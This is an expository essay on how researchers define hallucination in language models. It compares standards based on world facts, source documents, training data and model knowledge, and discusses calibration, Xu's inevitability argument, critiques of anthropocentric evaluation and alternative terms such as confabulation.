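# Judging Language Model Hallucinations: Human Standards of Accuracy and the Model's Own Learning Process

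## What counts as a hallucination, and by which standard

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible, confidently stated output that fails some standard of correctness. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked about the environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower and answers that the work led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.

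The tiger is an easy case. In harder cases, whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on which standard applies: the facts of the world, a document the user supplied, the model's training text, or whatever the model has stored from that text. A doctor or lawyer who relies on an answer cares mostly about the facts, while an engineer who wants to know why it was wrong has to look at how the model learned. People in the field disagree about how separate these questions are, and about whether a human standard of factual accuracy suits a system that learned by predicting text.

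### How a language model is made

Developers start with pretraining. They collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. At every position the model puts out a probability for each token in its vocabulary. For an input $x$ and a continuation $y$ made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the step-by-step guesses:

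$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" and the year is a single token. If the model gave 1931 a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. The calculation doesn't use the year the bridge actually opened, so a false sentence shifts the parameters in the same way as a true one would.

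People write "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than they write the same of Lyon, so a model that predicts text well still learns, indirectly, to reproduce many facts. It also generalizes, meaning that it applies patterns from its training examples to new cases. This lets it write a sensible sentence about a bridge that no training text describes, but also lets it give a plausible opening year that may be wrong.

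After pretraining, a language model mostly just completes text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Huang and colleagues describe two common stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the language model to favour responses that score well with the second model.

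Accuracy can influence both stages. Developers may check the example responses, raters may prefer the answer they recognize as correct, and some training rewards final answers that match an answer key. But the training signal usually applies to the whole response, so it combines accuracy with tone, length and helpfulness. A rater who doesn't know when the bridge opened can't penalize a response for giving the wrong year. Neither stage normally includes labeling each statement as true or false.

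### How the word acquired several meanings

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it meant filling in plausible detail, for instance when sharpening a blurry image, without implying a fault. Machine translation researchers then used it for a failure in which a translation is fluent but unrelated to its source sentence. They could identify one by comparing the translation with the source, without checking facts about the world.

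Summarization research also judged text against its source, but in finer detail. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles and collected a one-sentence summary of each from each of four automatic systems, plus the introductory sentence written by the BBC journalist. Three trained annotators read every article-summary pair and marked any part of the summary that the article did not support. They were told to ignore the summary's quality, and a true statement counted as a hallucination if the article gave no basis for it.

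By that rule, all three annotators agreed on a hallucination in 73.1% to 79.3% of the systems' summaries and in 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences. The journalists had included things they knew that the article did not repeat.

Maynez and colleagues then asked annotators to check the systems' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. For the best system, which started from a pretrained model, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the article, and the figure rose to 34.7% when true additions were also accepted. The rise was small because over 90% of what the systems added from outside the article was wrong. The researchers did not run this check on the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be factual. If they were right, the journalists' sentences are nearly always true but are unfaithful to the article about as often as the systems' summaries, so faithfulness scores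 alone would not distinguish the two.

The systems added unsupported detail partly because they had learned by imitating sentences like the journalists', which were full of details that the articles lacked. They had also learned to maximize the probability of those sentences word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the article. Imitation does not explain all the errors, though, since the systems garbled material from the article itself in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists.

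The literature often calls these two kinds of fault intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. The article also reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready within the year, although clinical trials have started. Another summary's claim that China has already begun such trials is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it may be true.

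Taken strictly, the source-based definition has odd results. Ji and colleagues count it as a form of hallucination when a model recites a real person's telephone number from its training data, because the number is not in the source the user provided. Most people would call that a privacy breach, which is a problem because the number is correct.

General-purpose chatbots came later and often answer from what they learned in training, with no source document, so the natural complaint is that an answer is false. Huang and colleagues therefore divide hallucinations into failures of factuality, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified, and failures of faithfulness, which depart from the user's instructions or documents or contradict themselves. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the broad notion formally. For a query $q$, let $F(q)$ be the set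 of all correct or acceptable responses; a response is a hallucination if it falls outside $F(q)$. This definition depends almost entirely on what counts as "acceptable". If $q$ asks for a date and $F(q)$ contains only correct dates, then the reply "I don't know" is a hallucination, though few people would call it one.

Researchers kept the older vocabulary when the subject changed, and they use "extrinsic" least consistently, so two papers can report rates of "extrinsic hallucination" and have counted different things. Huang and colleagues restate the traditional definition but narrow it to statements that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (2024), a study of machine-written legal analysis, applies the term to conflicts with external sources and facts. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026),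 Agnimo, Korba and colleagues apply it to output unsupported by knowledge that the model should have met in pretraining. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) keeps the original split and defines hallucination as output that is either missing from the source or factually incorrect, which are two different tests. For example, if a summary includes a true statement that is missing from the article, that statement is extrinsic in the original sense but not in the legal study's sense, because it conflicts with no fact.

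In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), the computational linguist Kees van Deemter examined existing classifications of hallucination and omission in data-to-text generation, the task of turning records or tables into sentences. He argued that researchers are still unclear about important aspects of how to evaluate generated text. He proposed a logic-based synthesis of the classifications, and argued that all current thinking about hallucination still has limitations. Including omission matters because a medical summary that leaves out a patient's allergy may contain no false or unsupported sentences, and a definition limited to such sentences would not cover the error.

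### Four standards and one bridge

Most of these definitions use one of four standards, or a blend of them. Under the world standard, a statement must be true of the world, as human sources establish it. Under the source standard, which researchers also call faithfulness, a document given to the model must support the statement. Under the data standard, the model's training data must support it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adopts the data standard for answers given without a document and treats factual correctness separately. Under the knowledge standard, the statement must agree with what the model can be shown to know, where "know" means only that the model reliably gives the same answer when people put the question in many different ways.

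A hypothetical example shows how far the standards can diverge. A bridge opened in 1932, but every text about it in the training data gives the year as 1931, perhaps because they all copied one mistaken guidebook. The model has learned this date well and answers 1931 however the question is phrased. On one occasion, a user asks when the bridge opened and gets one of four replies.

| Reply | World standard | Data standard | Knowledge standard |
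|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | Hallucination: the year is false | No hallucination: every training text supports it | No hallucination: it matches the model's reliable answer |
| "1932" | No hallucination: the year is true | Hallucination: no training text supports it | Hallucination: it departs from the model's reliable answer |
| "1947" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "I don't know" | No hallucination: it makes no claim about the bridge | No hallucination, though the data did contain an answer | No false claim about the bridge, but arguably a false report about the model |

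The source standard has no column because the user supplied no document. If the user had pasted in a page with the misprint 1947, 1947 would be the only faithful answer, even though it fails every other standard.

The two standards lead to opposite verdicts on both 1931 and 1932. By the world standard, the model is wrong when it answers 1931, and this is the verdict that matters to somebody writing a plaque for the bridge. By the data standard, nothing went wrong inside the model, because it learned what the texts contained and reproduced it. The mistake came from the guidebook, so more or better training on the same texts would only make the model more likely to answer 1931.

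The answer 1932 is a stranger case, because it is correct and Li and colleagues would still call it a hallucination. They use the term "procedural hallucination" for a response whose statements are all true but which no training example supports, because its correctness is then a coincidence. This reasoning has some merit. A model that departs from everything it learned and happens to give the right year for one bridge will not keep doing so for others, so the answer is poor evidence that the model is reliable. But the year is still right, and the user has no cause for complaint. The argument supports a judgment about the process behind the answer, and applying that judgment to the answer itself takes a further step. Their definition also allows for sound inference. If the training data gave the date of the opening ceremony in a form from which 1932 follows, the data would support 1932 even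 if that year appeared nowhere in the text.

In the table, the data and knowledge standards agree about every year, but only because this model learned accurately from its texts. Suppose it had confused the bridge with another and reliably answered 1947. Then 1947 would pass the knowledge standard but fail the data standard. The world standard gives both models the same mark, but the difference between them is useful to a developer, since the first model needs better texts and the second needs better learning.

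Whether the reply "I don't know" is accurate depends on what "know" means. If a model has stored the wrong year, 1931, for the bridge's opening, the reply is accurate in ordinary English, because nobody can know something false. On the thin meaning of "know", the reply is inaccurate because the model has an answer and withheld it. Anyone who uses the knowledge standard has to decide whether a reliably stored falsehood counts as knowledge.

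### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is stated confidently, so perhaps the lack of a warning that the answer may be wrong matters more than the error itself.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches a confidence of 70% to a thousand answers and about 700 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 400 are, it is overconfident. The model may state its confidence in words, or researchers may compute it from token probabilities or from how much the answers vary when they repeat a question. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A developer who trusts the confidence figures can have the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

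Both ideas still need a standard. Someone must grade the 70% answers to find out how often they were right, and a grader whose answer key lists 1931 will disagree with one whose key lists 1932. In the bridge case, measuring hesitation won't give any warning either, because all the texts agree and so do the model's answers.

Measured confidence can also be a weak guide to hallucination in less contrived cases. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on four benchmarks, to see whether high uncertainty went along with hallucination. One benchmark used the source standard, with human annotators marking passages that the supplied text did not support, whether or not they were true. Two checked answers against Wikipedia, as a stand-in for what the model should have seen in training. The last used questions about things that do not exist and recorded whether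 the model avoided treating them as real. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and varied widely with the benchmark and the model, so a method that did well in one setting did not reliably do well in another.

That experiment used two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral 7B, all small and several years old, because the researchers needed human-annotated responses from models whose internal probabilities they could read. The result may not hold for current systems. But it does show that "the model was unsure" and "the model hallucinated" are separate findings, and that how much they differ depends partly on which standard is used to label hallucinations.

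### A definition with the standard left open

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, then asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering, where questions come without a document, might disagree because the answer is true.

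In a June 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues argue that both researchers use the same underlying definition but fill in its details differently. Their proposal has four components that an evaluator must specify.

The reference world model is whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a document, a database, a chess position with the rules of chess, or a Wikipedia snapshot. It is written as $W = (S, H, R)$, where $S$ is a set of possible states of the world, $H$ is a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and $R$ is a set of rules about which combinations of states and histories are allowed.

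The view function $V(W, x)$ selects the part of that world relevant to an input $x$. In the paper's examples, this part is what the model has available: a whole article, a few retrieved documents, or only its own memory.

The conflict policy $P$ determines which source wins when sources disagree. The document may override outside knowledge, or the other way round.

The truth function $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ then marks each atomic claim $c$, a single checkable statement extracted from the answer, as true, false or unknown. With $C(y)$ for the set of atomic claims in an output $y$, the definition is short:

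$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Specifying $W$ resolves the dispute about Holmes. The claim that Holmes has no real address is false if $W$ is the passage and the policy is that the passage overrides everything else, but it is true if $W$ is the real world. Similarly, for the bridge, 1931 is a hallucination if $W$ is the historical record, but 1932 is the hallucination if $W$ is the training texts.

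The definition also applies outside question answering. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent is told to click the "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, and the agent reports that it is clicking Submit. Here $W$ is the page's actual structure, and the claim that a Submit button exists is false. If the agent had described the page correctly but clicked Cancel through poor judgement, Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error.

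They use the same example to answer those who see hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration. A well-calibrated agent whose picture of the page lacks a button that is there could report that it is unsure how to proceed. It would not have hallucinated, but the payment would still not go through, because abstaining prevents the false statement without fixing whatever would have caused it.

The proposal is less unified than its title suggests, partly because of how it treats "unknown" claims. An extrinsic hallucination, as Ji and colleagues define it, is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Such a claim would naturally be marked "unknown", and the formula does not count unknown claims as hallucinations. An evaluator can include them by adding a rule that the document is complete and that anything it omits is false. The paper's summarization example has a rule that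 the article is a complete description of events. But then that rule, rather than the shared definition, determines whether the most common kind of error in the BBC study counts as a hallucination.

The other concerns whether hallucination is defined by the model's internals or by its output. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modeling, and they distinguish it from cases where a model has some internal sign of its uncertainty but training has pushed it towards confident answers anyway. The formula, however, only compares the output with $W$, so it treats a false year the same way whether the model stored it, guessed it, or had the right one available and produced another. Separating those cases takes evidence about the model's internals or its training. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate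 by overclaiming.

These faults can be fixed, and they don't remove the need to specify the standard being used. A claim that some technique cuts hallucinations by 40% has no definite meaning until the researchers state what they counted as true, what the model could see, and which source took precedence. A model can also become more faithful to documents and less factually accurate without contradiction, because the two results are measured against different standards.

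The proposal does not offer a way to choose between references. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open-domain questions have no complete reference world, and they suggest a bounded, versioned substitute such as curated knowledge bases or clinical guidelines. This shifts the task from judging absolute truth to judging consistency with a named reference. They also accept that conflict policies may be subjective where sources disagree. An evaluator who names the historical record and one who names the training texts can therefore both follow the definition exactly and reach opposite verdicts on the answer 1931. Any reason to prefer one reference has to come from outside the definition, such as what the answer is for or what we can reasonably expect of a system that learned in this way.

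## The argument that human standards misjudge a machine learner

A learner with limited experience will get some new cases wrong, and it seems harsh to hold that against it. Xu (2025) uses this idea in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* to criticise how people judge language models. He argues that the same process produces both useful and false answers, that no engineering will remove all the false ones, and that people should therefore tolerate them to some degree. He writes that calling hallucinations categorically unacceptable risks an "overly anthropocentric standard", one centred too much on human beings. Some steps of this argument are much stronger than others.

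### From finite examples to unavoidable error

Xu begins by treating a language model as a mapping, a rule that takes an input and returns an output. If $x$ is the text so far, $g(x)$ is the next token, and repeating the step gives a whole answer $f(x)$:

$$g_0(x) = g(x), \qquad g_1(x) = g([x, g_0(x)]), \qquad f(x) = [g_0(x), g_1(x), \dots, g_n(x)]$$

This description is incomplete. In practice, the software usually picks each token partly by chance, so one prompt can lead to several answers. But the description covers both a freshly pretrained model and a finished assistant, since post-training only adjusts the same mapping. It is good enough for Xu's aim of bringing language models under the theory that already covers simpler learning systems.

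Training examples never cover every input. Nobody could write out every possible sum of two whole numbers, so a model has to answer most sums by extending a pattern, and any finite set of examples fits many patterns. Xu draws this as dots with different curves passing near or through them. A little algebra makes the same point. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3. The line $f(x) = x$ fits them perfectly, but so does

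$$f_c(x) = x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

for any value of $c$, because the added part is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At $x = 4$ the line gives 4, and the curve with $c = 1$ gives 10. Nothing in the examples favours 4. People prefer it because they expect simple rules, and that expectation comes from somewhere else.

Xu then appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, no method beats all others across every possible problem. Xu takes this to mean that nobody can call one fitted mapping better than another without an assumption about which cases will come up. On this view, an output that looks like a hallucination compared with the training examples might turn out to be a fact.

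Under what Xu calls the Closed World assumption, future cases follow the same regularities as the training examples, and more data and careful training can make errors rare. Under the Open World assumption, a system has to cope with unbounded space, time and tasks, and the future may not resemble the past. Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day and concludes that it always will be, until the day it is slaughtered. An AI system exploring an unfamiliar planet would be in a similar position. Since a general-purpose system has to work in an open world, Xu concludes that some of its generalizations are bound to be false. He prefers this argument to earlier mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable because he finds their definitions too restrictive.

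### How much No Free Lunch proves

The theorem Xu cites concerns optimization, the search for the best value of a function, but a counting argument gives the counterpart for prediction. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to seven out of ten yes/no questions and must predict the other three. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of answers to those three, so eight possible worlds fit everything the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts for a given question, it is right in four of the eight worlds and wrong in four. With $m$ unseen questions, every learner has the same average accuracy over all worlds $w$:

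$$\frac{1}{2^m} \sum_{w} \text{accuracy}(w) = \frac{1}{2}$$

On average across all possible worlds, a brilliant learner and a coin toss do equally well. That average gives equal weight to every world, however disorderly, including worlds where addition works normally up to 14,158 and then becomes erratic. People use language models in only one world, where Paris remains the capital of France from one sentence to the next, and some learners do far better than others in that world. Xu accepts that a method can do better when problems have a structure that suits it.

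The theorem doesn't show that a learner must make mistakes, either. In one of the eight worlds, a learner that predicts three yeses gets everything right. But without assumptions, the learner has no guarantee in advance that it is in that world. Xu moves rather quickly from "no guarantee of being correct" to "inevitably incorrect".

The open world can fill most of that gap. Suppose a model has some small chance $\varepsilon$ of error on each new question, and that its errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one error in $N$ questions is

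$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and people ask ten million questions, this comes to more than 99.99%. So Xu is very likely right that a model in wide use will generalize falsely sooner or later. But hallucinations are inevitable in Xu's sense both for a model that errs once in a million answers, which would be a remarkable success, and for one that errs once in ten. Inevitability alone is therefore no reason to accept any particular error rate.

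### False memorization and false generalization

Xu reserves the word "hallucination" for two kinds of error and excludes outdated knowledge. By his definition, a system isn't hallucinating if it learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true.

In a Type I hallucination, or false memorization, the output conflicts with a fact in the training data. Xu compares this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. He considers Type I errors correctable in principle because the training data are finite, so developers can keep adjusting the mapping until it reproduces them.

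In a Type II hallucination, or false generalization, a system could plausibly extend its past experience in several ways and adopts one that turns out to be wrong. Xu's human example is inferring from limited observation that the Earth is the centre of the universe. More data can correct any one of these errors, but new cases keep arriving, so Xu considers the type as a whole unavoidable.

The split is useful, but it omits false answers that a model recalls correctly from false training texts. In the earlier example, a bridge opened in 1932, but every training text gives 1931. An answer of 1947 would be a Type I error, because the model would have recalled its texts incorrectly. An answer of 1931 would also be false, but it fits none of Xu's categories, because the model would have recalled its texts perfectly without generalizing, and the opening date hasn't changed since. Xu writes of "facts"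 in the training data, which assumes that the data are true.

A bigger difficulty is that generalization isn't equally useful for every question. Xu considers whether a model could avoid Type II errors by saying "I don't know" whenever the answer isn't in its training data, and replies that nobody wants such a machine. Given $1 + 1 = 2$ and the rule $x \times 2 = x + x$, a system that won't say what $1 \times 2$ is would be little better than a database search. This reply is good for multiplication but poor for a bridge whose opening date appears in no text. No rule lets a model derive that date from facts about other bridges, so an answer of 1947 is a guess at a plausible year, and a model could refrain from giving it without losing any ability that people value.

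Xu describes Type II errors in two ways that classify such cases differently. At one point he describes them as false generalization to anything absent from the training data, which would include the invented date. Later he describes them as failures to give a correct answer that is absent from the data but "inferable from a human perspective", which would exclude it. Under the broad description, abstention could prevent many Type II errors with little loss. Under the narrow one, the argument about unavoidable generalization doesn't cover invented dates, names and references, which are among the errors users complain about most.

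Xu partly answers this in his discussion of detectors, which are models that developers train to catch another model's errors. A detector must also generalize to new cases, so it will sometimes fail too, and Xu says that this merely displaces the problem. The same applies to a model that has to judge when to say "I don't know". But an imperfect check can still be very useful. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them false, and a detector blocks 8 of the false answers and 5 of the true ones. The user sees 87 answers, of which 2 are false, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 2.3%, but the user loses five true answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the answers are for.

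### Whether an unavoidable error is still wrong

The turkey's forecast was reasonable given its evidence, but it was false, and the error mattered to the turkey. Xu's argument bears on how much blame a learner or its developer deserves and on what a customer can sensibly demand. It doesn't affect whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that the bridge opened in 1947.

Xu's conclusion is more guarded than his title. He says that people shouldn't dismiss hallucinations as "entirely" wrong, just as visual illusions aren't entirely wrong from the perspective of the mechanisms behind them. One of his examples is Edward Adelson's checker shadow, a picture of a checkerboard in which two squares are the same shade of grey, but one looks much lighter because it seems to lie in a shadow. The visual system allows for the shadow, which is sensible when looking at real objects. An error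 can come from a mechanism that usually works well, and anyone who wants to understand the error should study the mechanism.

So far the comparison helps Xu, but people know that the checker shadow is an illusion only because they can cover the rest of the picture, or measure the two squares, and find that the shades match. They don't conclude that the measurement is biased against human vision. In the scene that the picture depicts, one square is painted lighter than the other, so the eye judges the scene correctly even though it misjudges the ink. The only comparable defence of an invented court case is that its name resembles the names of real cases. People also guard against illusions that are dangerous, as when pilots train to trust their instruments over their own sense of balance.

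Human standards also reappear inside Xu's argument. He identifies a false generalization by its divergence from "an accepted standard", which is one that humans accept. To deal with hallucination, he proposes tolerating it, building systems that keep adapting, and making errors "intelligible and acceptable to humans", for example by using representations closer to human concepts. The last aim is reasonable, but odd for somebody who worries about anthropocentrism. Xu also doesn't discuss the risk that people may overlook errors that fit the way they think more easily than absurd ones.

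"Human standard" can mean that a system should work as people do, with human abilities and human kinds of mistakes. It can also mean that statements should be true, where people happen to be the ones who check. The argument is more convincing against the first standard than against the second. The checkers can be wrong, as astronomers once were about the Earth, but people corrected the astronomers by looking at the sky more carefully, without adopting a less human idea of truth.

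### The wider case against human yardsticks

Other researchers have criticized human-centred evaluation without relying on inevitability. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study in which human bias affects how researchers interpret a machine vision experiment. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists five anthropomorphic assumptions that shape work on language models, including that they should be evaluated on benchmarks originally meant for people.

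*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the fullest philosophical version of this argument. It builds on a distinction between competence and performance from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and cites a 2020 paper by Chaz Firestone on using that distinction to compare humans with machines. Competence usually means the knowledge behind an ability, and performance means the behaviour that people observe. For example, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because they panic.

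Because talk of knowledge might itself seem too human, Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction in terms of performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches "some normative standard of success on a task". Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers are quick to point out when a language model succeeds without competence, but slow to consider that it might fail despite having it.

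They call one form of this bias auxiliary oversight, the assumption that failing a test always shows that the model lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. Their clearest example comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who tested in 2024 whether language models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Hu and Frank asked the model which sentence was better English, and they also compared the probabilities it gave each one. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so asking the question added a separate difficulty, and a model could track grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

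Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In an experiment by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that chose the wrong word in a sentence about glow sticks and jars after a few rounds of internal computation, but the right one after more rounds. They add that memorized answers can interfere with a general solution that a network has already learned.

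The other bias they describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human method as evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model does well. If a model learns a method of addition that works for all numbers but that no person would use, Millière and Rathkopf say that it can add. A giant table of memorized sums would not qualify, because it would be useless for any sum outside the table. They judge a method by whether it extends to new cases, regardless of how closely it resembles human thought.

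Auxiliary factors can be used to excuse any failure, and one dispute that Millière and Rathkopf discuss shows how hard it is to tell when the excuse is valid. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched average human performance on letter puzzles, such as working out how ABC became ABE and doing the same to MNO. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. This leaves open whether counting is an auxiliary factor or part of reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf's test is whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that explain its successes, which requires a fairly good idea of how the system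 works.

### From competence to the truth of an answer

This argument does not remove the human standard. Millière and Rathkopf define performance by reference to a standard of success, and in the grammar experiment that standard was English as people speak it. They object to concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, but the model may still have failed the test.

The distinction between what a system could do in ideal conditions and what it does on one occasion also applies to facts. Suppose a user needs the date of a bridge for a plaque. The model answers 1947 when the user demands a one-word reply, but gives the correct date, 1932, when it has room to work through what it has stored about the bridge. The model arguably has the competence, and a developer who concluded that the date was missing would try the wrong repair. The reply 1947 is still false, and a user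 who received only that reply would put the wrong date on the plaque.

Mechanistic chauvinism applies better here. Li and colleagues' term "procedural hallucination," discussed earlier, covers true answers that nothing in the training data supports. A model that reaches 1932 by luck doesn't count as competent under Millière and Rathkopf's criterion. But if it reaches 1932 by a reliable inference that a person wouldn't make, they would warn against calling the answer a coincidence merely because the inference looks strange.

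Statements also differ from test answers in what they do for a listener. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a chapter for a book on the philosophy of communicating with AI, starts from the idea that assertions always create commitments and entitlements. When a colleague says that a bridge opened in 1947, the listener gains some right to rely on the statement and to complain if it's wrong. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, it's unclear who has taken on the commitment, which the chapter calls a "speech act responsibility gap". If this is right, evidence about the model's hidden abilities doesn't help the listener much, because the listener needs the sentence to be true or somebody to answer for it.

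### Error as a departure from the phenomenon

Rathkopf (2026), one of the philosophers who diagnosed anthropocentric bias, gives the most direct reply to the idea that a learner should be judged against its training data. His paper *From Hallucination to Reliability* examines generative AI in science, where a model produces protein structures or weather maps instead of sentences. He agrees that hallucination is inevitable. There are about $10^{130}$ possible chains of 100 amino acids, for instance, and no realistic set of training data could determine the correct outputs for so many chains. But he holds that an error is a departure from the target phenomenon, the thing in the world that scientists want to learn about, and that the training data are only a means of learning about it.

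Rathkopf argues against a definition by Aithal and colleagues (2025), who studied small diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in stages. If $q(x)$ is the probability density of the real data at an output $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold, the hallucinations are the outputs in the set

$$H_\epsilon(q) = \{x \mid q(x) \le \epsilon\}$$

Aithal and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if data like it hardly ever occur. They also built a filter that, in their tests, removed 95% of such outputs and kept the great majority of the rest. Rathkopf accepts this for artificial datasets, where researchers know the process that generated the data. In real research, though, an output unlike anything in the data may be a mistake or a discovery, and such a filter would remove both. In the bridge example, it would discard 1932 and keep 1931.

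Rathkopf's own definition has three conditions. The output must misrepresent its target, as outputs of that kind are usually interpreted. The misrepresentation must be unintended, unlike a deliberate simplification such as a frictionless surface. And it must come from the model's generative activity rather than the training data or the input.

Under this definition, 1932 isn't a hallucination, because it's true. The copied misprint 1931 isn't one either, though it is still an error. So Rathkopf uses the facts to decide whether an output is wrong, and the learning process to decide what kind of error it is. Xu's two types could fit this scheme as accounts of where an error came from, without changing the standard of truth.

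People still decide what an output is taken to show. Rathkopf gives the example of a website that generates realistic pictures of cats that don't exist. The pictures misrepresent if they are taken as photographs of particular cats, but they can be perfectly informative as examples of what cats generally look like. Once people have settled what an output claims, whether it's correct depends on the cats, bridges or proteins it describes.

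His main case study shows what researchers can do with errors they can't eliminate. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, but the model sometimes generates a neat, compact structure for them. Its developers reduced the problem by adding training examples in which another model had predicted such stretches as loose loops. They also trained a separate part of the network to predict how far a generated structure would differ from experimental ones. The system uses those predictions, along with physical rules, to rank candidate structures, and it marks the regions of the chosen structure where confidence is low. The developers then checked, on proteins outside the training set, that low confidence identified regions with no stable shape.

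This partly answers Xu's objection to detectors. The part that predicts error also has to generalize, but it learned a different task from the part that generates structures, so the two need not fail on the same cases. The developers could also test it against experiments. Rathkopf recommends tolerating a model that errs within a workflow that catches or flags the errors, which is much stricter than accepting the errors themselves. He adds that learning to recognize a hallucination doesn't stop it being one, just as a familiar optical illusion remains an illusion.

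The reply has limits. Rathkopf thinks that such workflows are possible only where scientists already know a lot about the phenomenon, and a chatbot that takes questions on any subject often works without that support. The misprinted bridge date also shows that the right standard can be hard to apply, since the answer 1931 was false all along but nobody could mark it as false until somebody found a better record.

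### Rival words and the standards they carry

Many writers dislike the word "hallucination", and their proposed replacements change more than the vocabulary. Tembine (2025), in *Machine Mirages*, reviews the dispute and finds no agreed definitions across disciplines, with some that contradict each other. (His own catalogue of machine errors runs to dozens of entries, including the "semiotic Frankenstein effect".)

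"Bullshit" has the most developed theory behind it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote in *On Bullshit*, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, that bullshit need not be false. Unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, because he doesn't care how things really are. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguished hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which isn't, and argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Slater also co-wrote an opinion piece in Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, which calls talk of hallucination misleading and potentially damaging.

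By this standard, a true answer can be as bad as a false one, because the fault lies in how the text relates to truth in general. The standard fits pretraining, which doesn't take truth into account, but it also makes the word "bullshit" useless for telling a correct date from an incorrect one. In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes keeping the word but judging it by the quality of a model's outputs.

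Supporters of the term "confabulation" borrow it from psychology, where it means filling gaps in memory with false content without intending to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, quote the journalist Benj Edwards, who preferred the term because ChatGPT fills gaps with "plausible-sounding words". The term attributes errors to missing stored information, so it fits a model that was never trained on the date of the bridge, but not one that memorized a misprint.

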